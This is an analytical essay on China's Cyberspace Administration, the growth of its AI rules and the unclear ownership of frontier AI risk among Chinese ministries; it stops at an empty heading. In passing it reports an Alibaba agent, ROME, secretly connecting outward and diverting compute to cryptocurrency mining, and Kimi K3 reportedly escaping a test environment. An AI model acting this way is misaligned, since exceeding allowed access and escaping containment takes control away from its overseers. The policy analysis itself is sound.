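# China's Cyberspace Administration as lead AI regulator and the question of who owns frontier AI risk

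## The Chinese bodies involved and what it means to own a risk

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's internet and data regulator, and it has written most of the country's binding rules on artificial intelligence. A company must register a chatbot with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on AI talks between Washington and Beijing, calls this filing system the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services in China.

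The agency that holds this power began by policing online speech. The State Council, China's cabinet, created its forerunner in May 2011 to clean up the internet, manage online news and content, and punish websites that broke the rules, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). Much of its AI work still concerns content. In a national campaign against the "misuse" of AI tools, cyberspace authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to figures the CAC gave in September 2026, reported in People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content that infringes the rights of minors. A model that helped someone attack a power grid, or that its developers could not switch off, would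 be a different kind of problem. Observers disagree about whether the CAC, or anyone else in China, is responsible for such problems.

### The party-state in outline

China's ministries answer to two parallel hierarchies, the government and the Chinese Communist Party. The State Council sits above the ministries in the government, while the Party's Central Committee has commissions for major fields such as internet policy, science and foreign affairs. Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, notes that each ministry involved in AI reports to a Party commission and that real political power lies with the Party. The bodies at the top give direction and approval but rarely work on the detail of a rule. Almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries, the CAC and the state planning commission.

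The CAC belongs to both the Party and state hierarchies. As a state regulator, it issues rules and fines companies. Under its other name, it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body that directs internet policy. A State Council notice of March 2018 described it as one institution with two nameplates and placed it among the organs directly under the Central Committee. China Media Project, a research group, traces the practice of giving one office two names to the Leninist model of paired Party and state structures, which the Chinese party adopted from the Soviet Union in the 1920s.

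This double identity gives the CAC a shorter route to the top leadership than an ordinary regulator would have, but also makes it harder to hold to account. When DigiChina examined the CAC in 2022, the agency did not publish its internal structure, its budget or the document that normally sets out a Chinese agency's duties and staffing. In 2021 it stopped the ride-hailing company DiDi from registering new users and ordered its apps removed from Chinese app stores. A year later it fined the company US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. It is also unclear whether anyone can sue the CAC. A court held in 2019 that its Harbin counterpart was not an administrative organ that could be sued, but the Shanghai counterpart appeared as a defendant a year later without disputing that it could be sued.

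Five bodies recur in any account of Chinese AI policy:

- The CAC regulates online content, data and algorithms. It also stands over two technical bodies, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy, telecoms and industry standards. Its institutes do much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules.
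- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) plans and funds research, and since 2023 has also housed the office of a Party commission on science and technology.
- The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the police ministry. It investigates cybercrime and enforces the rules on network security.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but never announced this.

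Published texts show which agencies signed a rule and what powers a law grants them, but the agencies' bargaining with one another is mostly hidden. Sheehan warns that parts of the 2026 guide are informed speculation.

### Rules with several signatures

Chinese agencies often publish a rule together, and the agency named first is normally the lead. According to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), the CAC usually brings an issue to the Party's leading bodies, drafts the rule with help from experts at institutes under other ministries, and then has those ministries co-sign the final text. Their signatures build support within the bureaucracy and add ways to enforce the rule.

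The CAC released the draft of the 2023 measures on generative AI, still the core rule for chatbots, under its own name in April 2023. The final order (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) records that a CAC office meeting adopted the text on 23 May and that six other bodies agreed to it: the NDRC, the education ministry, MOST, MIIT, MPS and the broadcasting regulator. The heads of all seven agencies signed, the CAC's first and the NDRC's second. Earlier rules had fewer signatories. The CAC, MIIT and MPS signed the 2022 rules for synthetic media, and the same three signed the 2021 rules for recommendation algorithms with the market regulator.

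Although signatures are good evidence of who drafted a rule and who had a stake in it, they don't reliably show who must act when something goes wrong. Seven agencies can all sign an order while each assumes that one of the other six is responsible for a particular danger.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, engineers who worry that a system may fail or get out of control talk about safety, while officials who worry about hackers, spies or unrest talk about security. In Chinese, both groups use *anquan*, as do censors, who call keeping forbidden material out of a service "content security".

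Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" each time *anquan* appears. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms require some developers to file an *anquan* self-assessment, which Sheehan translates as a "security" report while noting that "safety" would be equally correct. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a non-binding list of AI risks and countermeasures first issued in 2024, has "safety" in its English title but "equal emphasis on development and security" in its first principle. The 2023 measures on generative AI also pair development with *anquan*. The Cybersecurity Law uses the word for both networks and the nation. In the translation of the amended law by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 3 places cybersecurity work under Party leadership and ties it to a "holistic approach to national security".

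This makes any mandate that uses the word ambiguous. An agency in charge of "AI *anquan*" might have a duty to prevent loss of control over a powerful model, prevent data leaks, or stop a chatbot from discussing forbidden politics, and the text alone often does not make clear which. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety and security would count as unsafe in freer societies. Whether or not that is right, the word *anquan* in an agency's remit does not show that the agency handles catastrophic risk.

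### What counts as a frontier safety risk

Frontier safety risk here means severe harm from the most capable AI models. One source is misuse, when people use a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is loss of control, when a system acts in ways people cannot direct, correct or stop. Misuse in this sense differs in severity from the fakes and vulgar videos that the CAC's campaign targets. For weapons and cyberattacks, *Safety Security Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at a model that significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the damage they can do.

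Cyberattack is the form of misuse that evaluators can measure most directly. An attacker who knows of a software flaw still needs a working program to exploit it, and writing one has traditionally taken expertise. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One benchmark gives the model a known vulnerability and tests whether it can build the complete attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The scores measure what the models could do for an attacker, not actual attacks. On this measure, American models posed the larger danger in mid-2026. China's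 state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that such models could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure.

An AI agent built by the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba provides a small example of loss of control. The agent, called ROME, carries out multi-step tasks on a computer by itself. *Let It Flow*, the 2025 paper on ROME, describes a training setup in which the agent works in sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain its actions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts that ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, neither of which its task authorised. The damage was nowhere near severe, so the case only illustrates how a catastrophe might begin. The worry is that a more capable system could behave the same way with access to something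 more important than spare processors.

One model can raise both concerns. In August 2026, two weeks after the cyber assessment, the research firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment that the British institute had developed (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, 2026).

Chinese official documents recognise these dangers. The 2024 edition of the TC260 framework, drawn up under CAC guidance, did not rule out that a future AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In the third edition, of September 2026, the committee warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Some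 in the industry think the problem is still mostly American. Thorbecke quotes Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, wondering whether Chinese models are advanced enough for this type of risk to arise. ROME suggests that at least minor versions of it have already occurred. But the framework is not binding, so describing a risk in it does not oblige any body to act.

### A working test of ownership

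Here, a body owns a risk if it has a duty to manage that risk, the skill to assess it, access to the systems that create it, the power to stop those systems, and accountability for failing to manage the risk. This is a working test for comparing the Chinese agencies, not a definition from Chinese law.

Aviation safety in the United States has all five elements of owning a risk. Federal law gives the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the duty to keep civil flight safe. The agency employs engineers and test pilots, sees design data and flight tests before it certifies a new aircraft, and can ground a whole fleet. If it fails, Congress can summon its head, and a separate crash investigator can publish the agency's mistakes.

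A regulator can own a risk and still manage it badly. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and it did not properly understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The agency's skill and access had weakened, but it still had the duty to oversee certification, and there was little doubt that it had to answer for the approval. Congress questioned the FAA's leaders and in 2020 tightened the rules on delegating such work to manufacturers.

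American AI policy is the opposite example. The Asia Society judges that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US member of the pair that tested Kimi K3, has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. But the center relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access, and it cannot block a release. The Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds a version of it in Beijing too.

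Two of the five, access and accountability, need more explanation when the subject is AI. An overseer needs access to more than paperwork. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes checking an agent's recorded use of its tools against a list of promises, but concedes that this check would miss a connection like ROME's if the agent opened it inside an ordinary command. An overseer with only the developer's tool records could therefore have seen nothing wrong. As for accountability, officials in a one-party state might answer to a Party superior who can dismiss them, rather than to courts and voters, but someone must be able to say that a particular body failed.

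An owner also doesn't have to do everything with its own staff. The FAA relies on manufacturers for much of its data. Likewise, the CAC should not be marked down merely because TC260 writes its standards and MIIT's institutes lend it experts. It should be judged on whether it can call on that help when needed and whether it still has to answer for the result.

There are three main views of who owns frontier AI risk in China. One is that the CAC already does, because it runs the mandatory registration and testing of models and has begun to extend its work from content to cyberattacks and loss of control. Another is that nobody does, because no single body has both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and authority over all the fields they affect. The third is that the Party leadership does, because it deliberately divided responsibility for AI among rival agencies and kept the important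 decisions for itself.

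## How the internet regulator came to write China's AI rules

The CAC's role in AI policy stems from decisions Chinese leaders made about websites years before ChatGPT. At the start of 2011, at least 14 ministries and offices shared control of the Chinese internet, and Mondaq's *China's New State Internet Information Office* describes poor coordination and conflict among them. On 4 May that year, the State Council announced a single office to oversee the internet, the State Internet Information Office. This forerunner of the CAC was to police content, approve online news businesses and steer the development of games and video, according to Xinhua's *China sets up State Internet information office* (2011). Its leaders came from other agencies. The director and one deputy were from the State Council's Information Office, and the other two deputies remained vice ministers at MIIT and MPS.

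The leadership rebuilt the office in 2014, making it the secretariat of a new Party leading group on cybersecurity chaired by Xi Jinping. On 26 August the State Council then issued the notice on which the CAC's powers still rest. The notice, one sentence long in DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014), put the "re-established" office in charge of internet content nationwide, including supervision and law enforcement. Xinhua's *New office to regulate Internet content in China* (2014) linked the decision to false reports and libel on social media. The notice did not mention algorithms, data or software, but it gave the CAC an unusual position. As NPC Observer (2023) explains, State Council offices of its class are supposed to assist the premier and have no administrative functions of their own, but the CAC can issue rules and enforce them.

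Even with these powers, the CAC lacked staff and money, borrowed people from other agencies, and developed rivalries with MIIT and MPS that held up the rules needed under the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, according to DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*. In March 2018, the Central Committee's reform plan, translated by CSET as *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2021), turned the leading group into the more permanent Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The plan also moved the technical centre behind CNCERT from MIIT to the CAC. DigiChina expected the change to strengthen the CAC but noted that the agencies' mandates still overlapped.

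### The science ministry's plan

China's AI policy began outside the Cyberspace Administration. In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, in which the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) played a large part. The plan aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030 and included a timetable for regulating the technology. Calero, who compared five Chinese AI governance proposals from 2016 to 2024 for CSET, found that the plan set ambitious goals without naming the bodies responsible for them.

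An expert committee connected to the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) issued eight AI principles in June 2019, including privacy and AI that is "secure/safe and controllable". In September 2021 the committee added ethical norms, under which humans should keep control of AI systems and bear ultimate responsibility for them. The norms were closer to today's worry about loss of control than anything the CAC was writing at the time, but they were not binding. MOST asked universities, laboratories and companies to set up their own ethics committees and largely left them to supervise themselves.

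Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, thought this approach did not suit a government that was becoming more hands-on with technology companies. MIIT's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), was developing tests and certificates for "trustworthy AI", but that work was also at an early stage. The CAC already had rules, and Sheehan thought it was clearly in the strongest position.

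### Recommendation algorithms and the registry

The first of those rules began with Toutiao, a news app made by ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. Toutiao used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published a rebuttal the same month and three more attacks in September 2017. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), the Party was troubled because Toutiao had let software choose the news. Since 1949 the Party had largely been able to decide which news people saw, and it could hold a person responsible if an outlet featured the wrong story.

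In April 2018, before it regulated recommendation algorithms, the CAC punished Toutiao by ordering app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks. To learn how the technology worked, in 2019 it asked an industry alliance led by CAICT to study these algorithms and deepfakes. In a broad content rule that December, it told platforms to use personalisation to promote approved material. A year later the Central Committee included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of legal problems to deal with by 2025. Sheehan counts this as a success for the CAC, which had made itself the regulator for both technologies and, by bringing them to the Party's attention, had helped to shape its own instructions.

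The CAC published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms alone in August 2021, then issued the final version in December with MIIT, MPS and the market regulator. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the text. The rule covers more than news because concerns from outside the CAC shaped it during drafting. In September 2020 a magazine reported that delivery apps set deadlines so tight that riders ran red lights to meet them. The article caused a public outcry, and advisers who helped with the drafting told Sheehan it was the reason the CAC added protections for workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. A ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices appeared only in the final text, most likely because the market regulator wanted it.

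The rule's lasting contribution was the algorithm registry. Any provider whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people had to file details within ten working days of starting the service. The public entries contain little, but the CAC's user manual shows that the registry also collects unpublished information, such as the datasets used in training and a security self-assessment. China has registries for many things, from building projects to car colours. MIIT's forerunner had run the early ones for websites, but the CAC ran this one. Its officials were not yet well prepared to use it. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Sheehan cites, they showed so little technical understanding at a meeting with ByteDance that the company's staff resorted to metaphors.

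### Deepfakes and the label

The second rule began with a video clip. In February 2019 an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a scene from a 1994 television drama, and the clip spread across the Chinese internet within days. That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. The first complaints were about privacy and people's rights to their own image, but officials soon worried about fabricated news as well. In November 2019 the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued a hurried rule requiring labels on fake audio and video.

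Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, published a report in May 2020 arguing that the word "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. The new term had never appeared in Chinese state media before. The CAC adopted it in its January 2022 draft, with a much wider definition that covered generated text as well as faces and voices. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's report may have partly backfired by drawing attention to so many other uses of the technology.

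The CAC, MIIT and MPS signed the final rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It required providers to mark synthetic content, with a visible label where the content might mislead people. It also reused the registry and extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. This extension became important because such suppliers soon included the makers of large language models.

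### The generative AI measures, before and after

The text of the deep synthesis rule already covered chatbots, but the CAC decided it needed another rule. Labels are less useful for text than for faked videos, and the existing rule applied only to services delivered over the internet. On 11 April 2023 the agency published a draft that required generative AI providers to use the existing registry and undergo an existing security assessment for online services, and added new and very demanding duties. The final text followed in July, which The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called an unusually quick turnaround. The table compares the draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final order.

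| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only, with an exemption for organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
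| Training data | Providers ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Forbidden output | Providers filter it and, within three months, retrain the model to prevent a repeat | Providers stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
| Assessment and filing | All services to the public | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
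| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No separate clause |
| Penalties where no other law provides one | Warnings and correction orders, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and correction orders, then suspension, with no fine |
| Signatories | The CAC | The CAC and six other bodies |

The accuracy clauses mattered most to developers. Language models sometimes invent facts, and nobody knew how to prevent this, so the draft would have put every chatbot in breach of the law from its first day. The final wording requires effort rather than perfect accuracy. The change of scope was also large, although the draft's Chinese text could be read more narrowly, as covering development only where it led to a public service. The CAC lost little by dropping the fine, because the maximum was about US$14,500 and the heavier penalties in the cybersecurity,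 data and privacy laws still applied.

The CAC gave up almost nothing on political content. Both texts require output to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and forbid subversion, separatism and the promotion of terrorism. The filing requirement became stricter in practice. Regulators began refusing to accept a company's registration until they were satisfied with its model, so registration worked much like licensing.

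The new signatories probably pushed for the softer wording. The NDRC, MIIT and MOST are all responsible for promoting economic or technological growth, and the final text gives "equal importance to development and security", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023) cites as a sign of the milder tone. The text also has new clauses on sharing computing power and building public stores of training data, which are matters for those agencies rather than for a content regulator. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, interpreted the changes as a shift between institutions, with the CAC playing a less prominent role.

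The signatures alone are weak evidence that other agencies won concessions. The CAC had also issued its two earlier drafts alone and added other agencies at the end, and it normally consults the ministries before a draft appears and again before the final text. Chinese companies and scholars had also criticised the April draft in public. Sheehan mentions "bureaucratic wrangling" and economic changes that altered the state's view of the trade-off. The new clauses make it likely that the development agencies won concessions, but their discussions were private, so outsiders cannot tell which agency asked for what, or whether the CAC had expected to give way.

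Two of the changes affect frontier risk, though there is no sign the drafters were thinking about it. The final measures do not cover a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for internal use. The draft would also have required providers to cut off users who wrote malicious software, which it listed along with spam and online hype, but the final text refers only to illegal activities in general.

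### The science ministry turns to strategy

MOST was itself being reorganised while the CAC was drafting its AI rules. In March 2023 the leadership announced changes to the Party and state that created a Central Science and Technology Commission and made all of MOST its working office. State Councilor Xiao Jie told legislators that China needed clearer leadership of science in the face of "external containment and suppression", according to Xinhua's *China to restructure ministry in sci-tech self-reliance drive* (2023). The goal was technological self-reliance, and regulating AI was not part of the explanation.

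MOST kept strategic planning, basic research, national laboratories and major research projects, but lost much of its contact with industry. The plan, printed in the Zhengzhou Evening News (2023), gave MIIT its work on high-tech industries, science parks and the technology market, while other departments took over science policy for farming, health and the environment. MOST also stopped managing individual research projects (MacroPolo, *The Technocracy*, 2024).

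Less conspicuously, the reform turned the national ethics commission for science and technology, previously a coordinating body of the State Council, into an expert committee under the new Party commission, according to CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*. That moved it closer to the Party leadership, but an expert committee is poorly placed to settle disputes between ministries. So the part of the system that had written about human control over AI had less administrative weight just as chatbots arrived.

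But the reorganisation cannot explain why the CAC was in the lead, because the recommendation algorithm and deep synthesis rules both came before it, and MOST had signed neither. At most, the reorganisation made it harder for MOST to catch up.

### Why the CAC and not another agency

The simplest explanation is that each of the three rules began with a worry about what people would see online, and the State Council had put the CAC in charge of online content in 2014. If the leadership's first fear about AI had been unsafe cars or faulty medical software, another ministry would probably have written the first rule. The CAC's job also includes monitoring online discussion, which makes it quick to respond to scandals such as those over Zao and the delivery riders.

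Other agencies also had power over content. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator went further than the CAC did by permanently banning a ByteDance joke-sharing app. It later co-signed some of the CAC's rules but did not lead any of the three. The CAC differed from other agencies in having a mandate for the whole internet and the authority to enforce it.

The CAC's enforcement powers explain why it overtook MOST, which could recommend an ethics committee but could not remove an app from a store. But the police and the market regulator can also punish companies, so enforcement powers do not explain why the CAC overtook them.

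Political rank is the hardest explanation to test, because its effects happen out of sight. Rank surely helped the CAC bring its issues before the Central Committee, and the CAC's 2018 promotion came before all three rules. But rank alone was not enough. From 2014 to 2018 the CAC served a group led by Xi and still could not prevail over MIIT and MPS. MOST has been the office of a Party commission since 2023, but it has not taken over the rules for chatbots.

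The best explanation therefore starts with concern about content, which determined the kinds of AI that China regulated first. The CAC had the enforcement powers to act on the problem, and its rank probably made it easier to get other ministries' support. Once the registry existed, the CAC could extend it to the next technology with a single clause, while any rival would have had to build a system from nothing. None of this had much to do with expertise in AI, which the CAC borrowed from CAICT, universities and the companies themselves.

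### Whether the lead has lasted

The CAC leads on AI because it regulates online content, so its lead might not last if AI regulation shifts to other areas. In July 2023 Sheehan predicted that the CAC's position could weaken as regulation moved towards driverless vehicles, finance and frontier research. MIIT seemed likely to gain from industrial uses of AI, and MOST might gain too if regulators turned their attention from online services to training the underlying models.

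MIIT has gained the most. In November 2023 it opened a pilot scheme for automated cars with the police, transport and housing ministries, but not the CAC. MOST and several other bodies had issued binding rules on ethics reviews of research that autumn, but MIIT published a draft specifically for AI ethics in August 2025. The CAC may also have lost some influence over overall policy, if the NDRC did receive the coordinating job, which the leadership never announced.

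The CAC has kept its role in the areas it first regulated. In March 2025 it issued new labelling rules for AI-generated content with MIIT, MPS and the broadcasting regulator, and rules on facial recognition with MPS. TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, has moved into frontier AI with a framework that covers loss of control. Sheehan thought it unclear whether the CAC could keep its lead in some areas, including frontier research. The most capable Chinese models reach the public mainly as chatbots and agents, so their makers still have to go to the CAC before launch.

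## What each ministry is responsible for now

China has no general AI law. Agencies get their authority over AI partly from the legislature's laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy, and partly from narrower rules that ministries write for particular technologies. Article 16 of the 2023 measures on generative AI divides the supervision of chatbots among agencies.

### The supervision clause

Under Article 16, departments manage generative AI services "based on their respective duties", as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The article lists eight fields: internet information, economic planning, education, science, industry, policing, broadcasting and the press. The authorities for every field except the press signed the measures.

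The clause has each department apply the duties it already has under other laws to generative AI, and gives none of them new powers. The education ministry deals with chatbots in schools and the police deal with AI-assisted fraud, because they were already responsible for schools and fraud. This works for familiar harms, but the clause does not name a lead department or set out how to resolve overlapping claims between departments. It also assigns no one to harms that no department was already responsible for, and no ministry seems to have had a legal duty concerning loss of control over AI before 2023.

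Other rules are clearer about who leads. Article 3 of the 2022 deep synthesis rule makes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) the national coordinator and leaves MIIT and MPS to supervise within their own duties. The 2026 measures on AI companions have a similar article. The 2023 measures name no coordinator, which is a further hint that the CAC made concessions to other agencies that year. The only task they assign to a single named department is for the CAC to notify the "relevant organs" when a foreign service breaks the rules, so that those organs can take technical measures against it.

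General administrative law fills part of the gap. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, when several agencies have jurisdiction, the one that opened a case first keeps it. If they cannot agree, their common superior decides. The Cybersecurity Law also requires a department that receives a report outside its remit to pass it to the one that has authority. Both rules work only if at least one agency has authority.

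The division of responsibility is unclear to some of the people who enforce it, even for content, where Chinese regulators have the most practice. In *Research on the content safety regulation of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Sheng, Liu and Yao describe the roles of the police, the CAC and MIIT as ambiguous and overlapping, and argue that this makes enforcement less effective. They work at the police ministry's research institute, so they have an interest in how the boundaries are redrawn, but they are also closer to the problem than most outside analysts.

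### The main binding rules

The table lists the national instruments that do most of the work.

| Instrument | Issued | In force | Lead | Co-signatories | Main risks addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm provisions | December 2021 | March 2022 | CAC | MIIT, MPS, market regulator | Manipulated opinion, unfair treatment of consumers and workers |
| Deep synthesis provisions | November 2022 | January 2023 | CAC | MIIT, MPS | Deepfakes and other deceptive synthetic media |
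| Generative AI measures | July 2023 | August 2023 | CAC | NDRC, MOST, MIIT, MPS, education ministry, broadcasting regulator | Forbidden content, unlawful training data, privacy |
| Content labelling measures | March 2025 | September 2025 | CAC | MIIT, MPS, broadcasting regulator | People mistaking AI output for real material |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | January 2026 | Standing Committee of the legislature | None | Network attacks, data leaks, forbidden information |
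| AI ethics review measures | March 2026 | March 2026 | MIIT | Nine other bodies | Ethical risks in AI research and development |
| Measures on emotionally interactive AI | April 2026 | July 2026 | CAC | NDRC, MIIT, MPS, market regulator | Emotional dependence, self-harm, harm to minors |
| Data security risk assessment measures | June 2026 | August 2026 | CAC | MIIT, MPS | Leaks and misuse of important data |
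| Police cyberspace inspection measures | August 2026 | October 2026 | MPS | None | Weak network and data security |

The CAC leads six of the nine instruments, and MIIT and MPS co-signed all six. The two instruments that another ministry leads are both from 2026.

The labelling measures keep the deep synthesis rule's visible labels and also require a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute AI-generated content must check for those labels, and app stores must ask developers whether they offer generative AI. The measures have no penalties of their own. According to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities deal with violations under existing laws. The supervision clause takes the same approach but lists more departments.

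The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, raised fines and widened the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The new Article 20 promises state support for AI research, training data and computing power. It also says the state "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision", in the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Of everything in the table, this wording comes closest to a general duty to watch for dangerous AI. But the article gives this duty only to "the state", and it names no ministry, sets no deadline and attaches no penalty. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* treats the article as a basis for later rules, with no detailed obligations of its own.

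The CAC was well placed to seek more authority. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the agency's Party office as one of the law's two principal drafters, alongside the legislature's legal staff. The law does not name the office as the body responsible for AI risk, and the published text does not show whether the office sought that role.

The April 2026 measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. They do not cover customer service bots, work assistants, educational tools or research tools. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and must remind any user who has been on the service for two hours to watch the time. If a user appears to be at risk of suicide, the provider must step in and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The draft went further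 and required a human to take over the conversation, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) in aisafetychina, the newsletter of the safety organisation Concordia AI. The measures also set out the most complete enforcement procedure of any of China's AI rules, so they are a good guide to what the CAC can do.

### The CAC

The CAC relies on the State Council's 2014 notice on content and on Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law, which makes it responsible for the overall coordination of cybersecurity work and for "related supervision and administration". The individual AI rules give it specific tasks.

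The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) mainly uses the algorithm registry and the security assessment in its everyday work. Under the measures that the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026, the provider of a companion service conducts its own security assessment and sends the report to the provincial cyberspace office. It must do so before launch, after a major technical change, when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, and when a security risk may affect national security or the public interest. The provincial office reviews the reports every year and shares them with other departments. It can order a new assessment or inspect the company in person. App stores must check that the paperwork exists before they list the app, so they also help enforce the rules.

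The fines in these measures are small, so suspension is the greater threat to a provider. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider that refuses to correct a violation can lose the right to operate the service and be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) if someone's life or health was harmed. National laws carry heavier fines. Under the Cybersecurity Law, a company that fails to remove forbidden information can be fined up to 10 million yuan when the consequences are exceptionally severe, and the authorities can close its website or revoke its business licence.

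The CAC uses these powers often. The first phase of its 2025 campaign removed more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, according to HSF Kramer. In April 2026 it began another campaign, against companies that had skipped the filing, reviewed their output poorly, or ignored the rules on training data and labels. The law firms' guide in Legal 500 interprets this as a move from writing rules to enforcing them, and notes that the agency opened a public platform for complaints about AI in June.

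Individual cases tend to concern privacy and content. Around the time the amended law took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China publicized a case against a Beijing company whose app recorded which other apps its users installed, even while running in the background. The app's AI avatar feature also requested storage access it did not need. The local authorities warned and fined the company for reasons unrelated to the AI's capabilities.

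### MIIT

The Cybersecurity Law requires MIIT, as the State Council's telecommunications department, to protect and supervise networks within its field. MIIT licenses telecoms businesses and writes industry standards. Under the companion measures, it can also summon a company's head, issue warnings and order a service to stop, on the same terms as the CAC.

MIIT's clearest recent use of its rule-making power was issuing ethics review measures with nine other bodies in 2026. MIIT is less obviously a safety regulator than the CAC, since its main job is to help Chinese industry grow. But it has the technical staff, and its licences give it leverage over companies that never offer a chatbot to the public.

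### MOST

MOST has the weakest coercive powers of the five. It signed the 2023 measures on generative AI, which list the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress among the sources of penalties, but it has signed none of the later CAC-led rules in the table.

MOST's recent work has consisted of plans. HSF Kramer credits MOST and other agencies with announcing a national action plan in July 2025 on AI infrastructure, open-source models and safety governance. Such a plan can direct money and attention, but it does not bind companies. People in China have told Sheehan that the ministry now sees itself as the equivalent of the White House's science office, which advises the president and does not regulate companies. MOST could stop funding a dangerous research project, but it would have little control over one that a company funded itself.

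### The NDRC and the market regulator

The NDRC's formal powers come from economic planning, not from its reported role as AI coordinator. It leads the State Council's "AI+" programme to spread AI through the economy and has much influence over computing infrastructure. Together with the commerce ministry, it also runs the security review of foreign investment, which can block a deal.

The NDRC co-signed the companion measures of April 2026, which give it a role in enforcement. Article 29 lists it among the departments that can summon the head of a company when a service poses a considerable risk. It is also among those that can punish violations under existing laws. Where no existing law sets a penalty, the measures name the CAC, MIIT and the police, but not the NDRC, as departments that can warn a provider or order it to stop. That list ends with "and others", so the omission may mean little,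 but it is consistent with the NDRC settling priorities between ministries and leaving them to police companies.

The State Administration for Market Regulation handles unfair competition and consumer protection and has recently acted against businesses that misused the names of well-known AI products.

### MPS and graded protection

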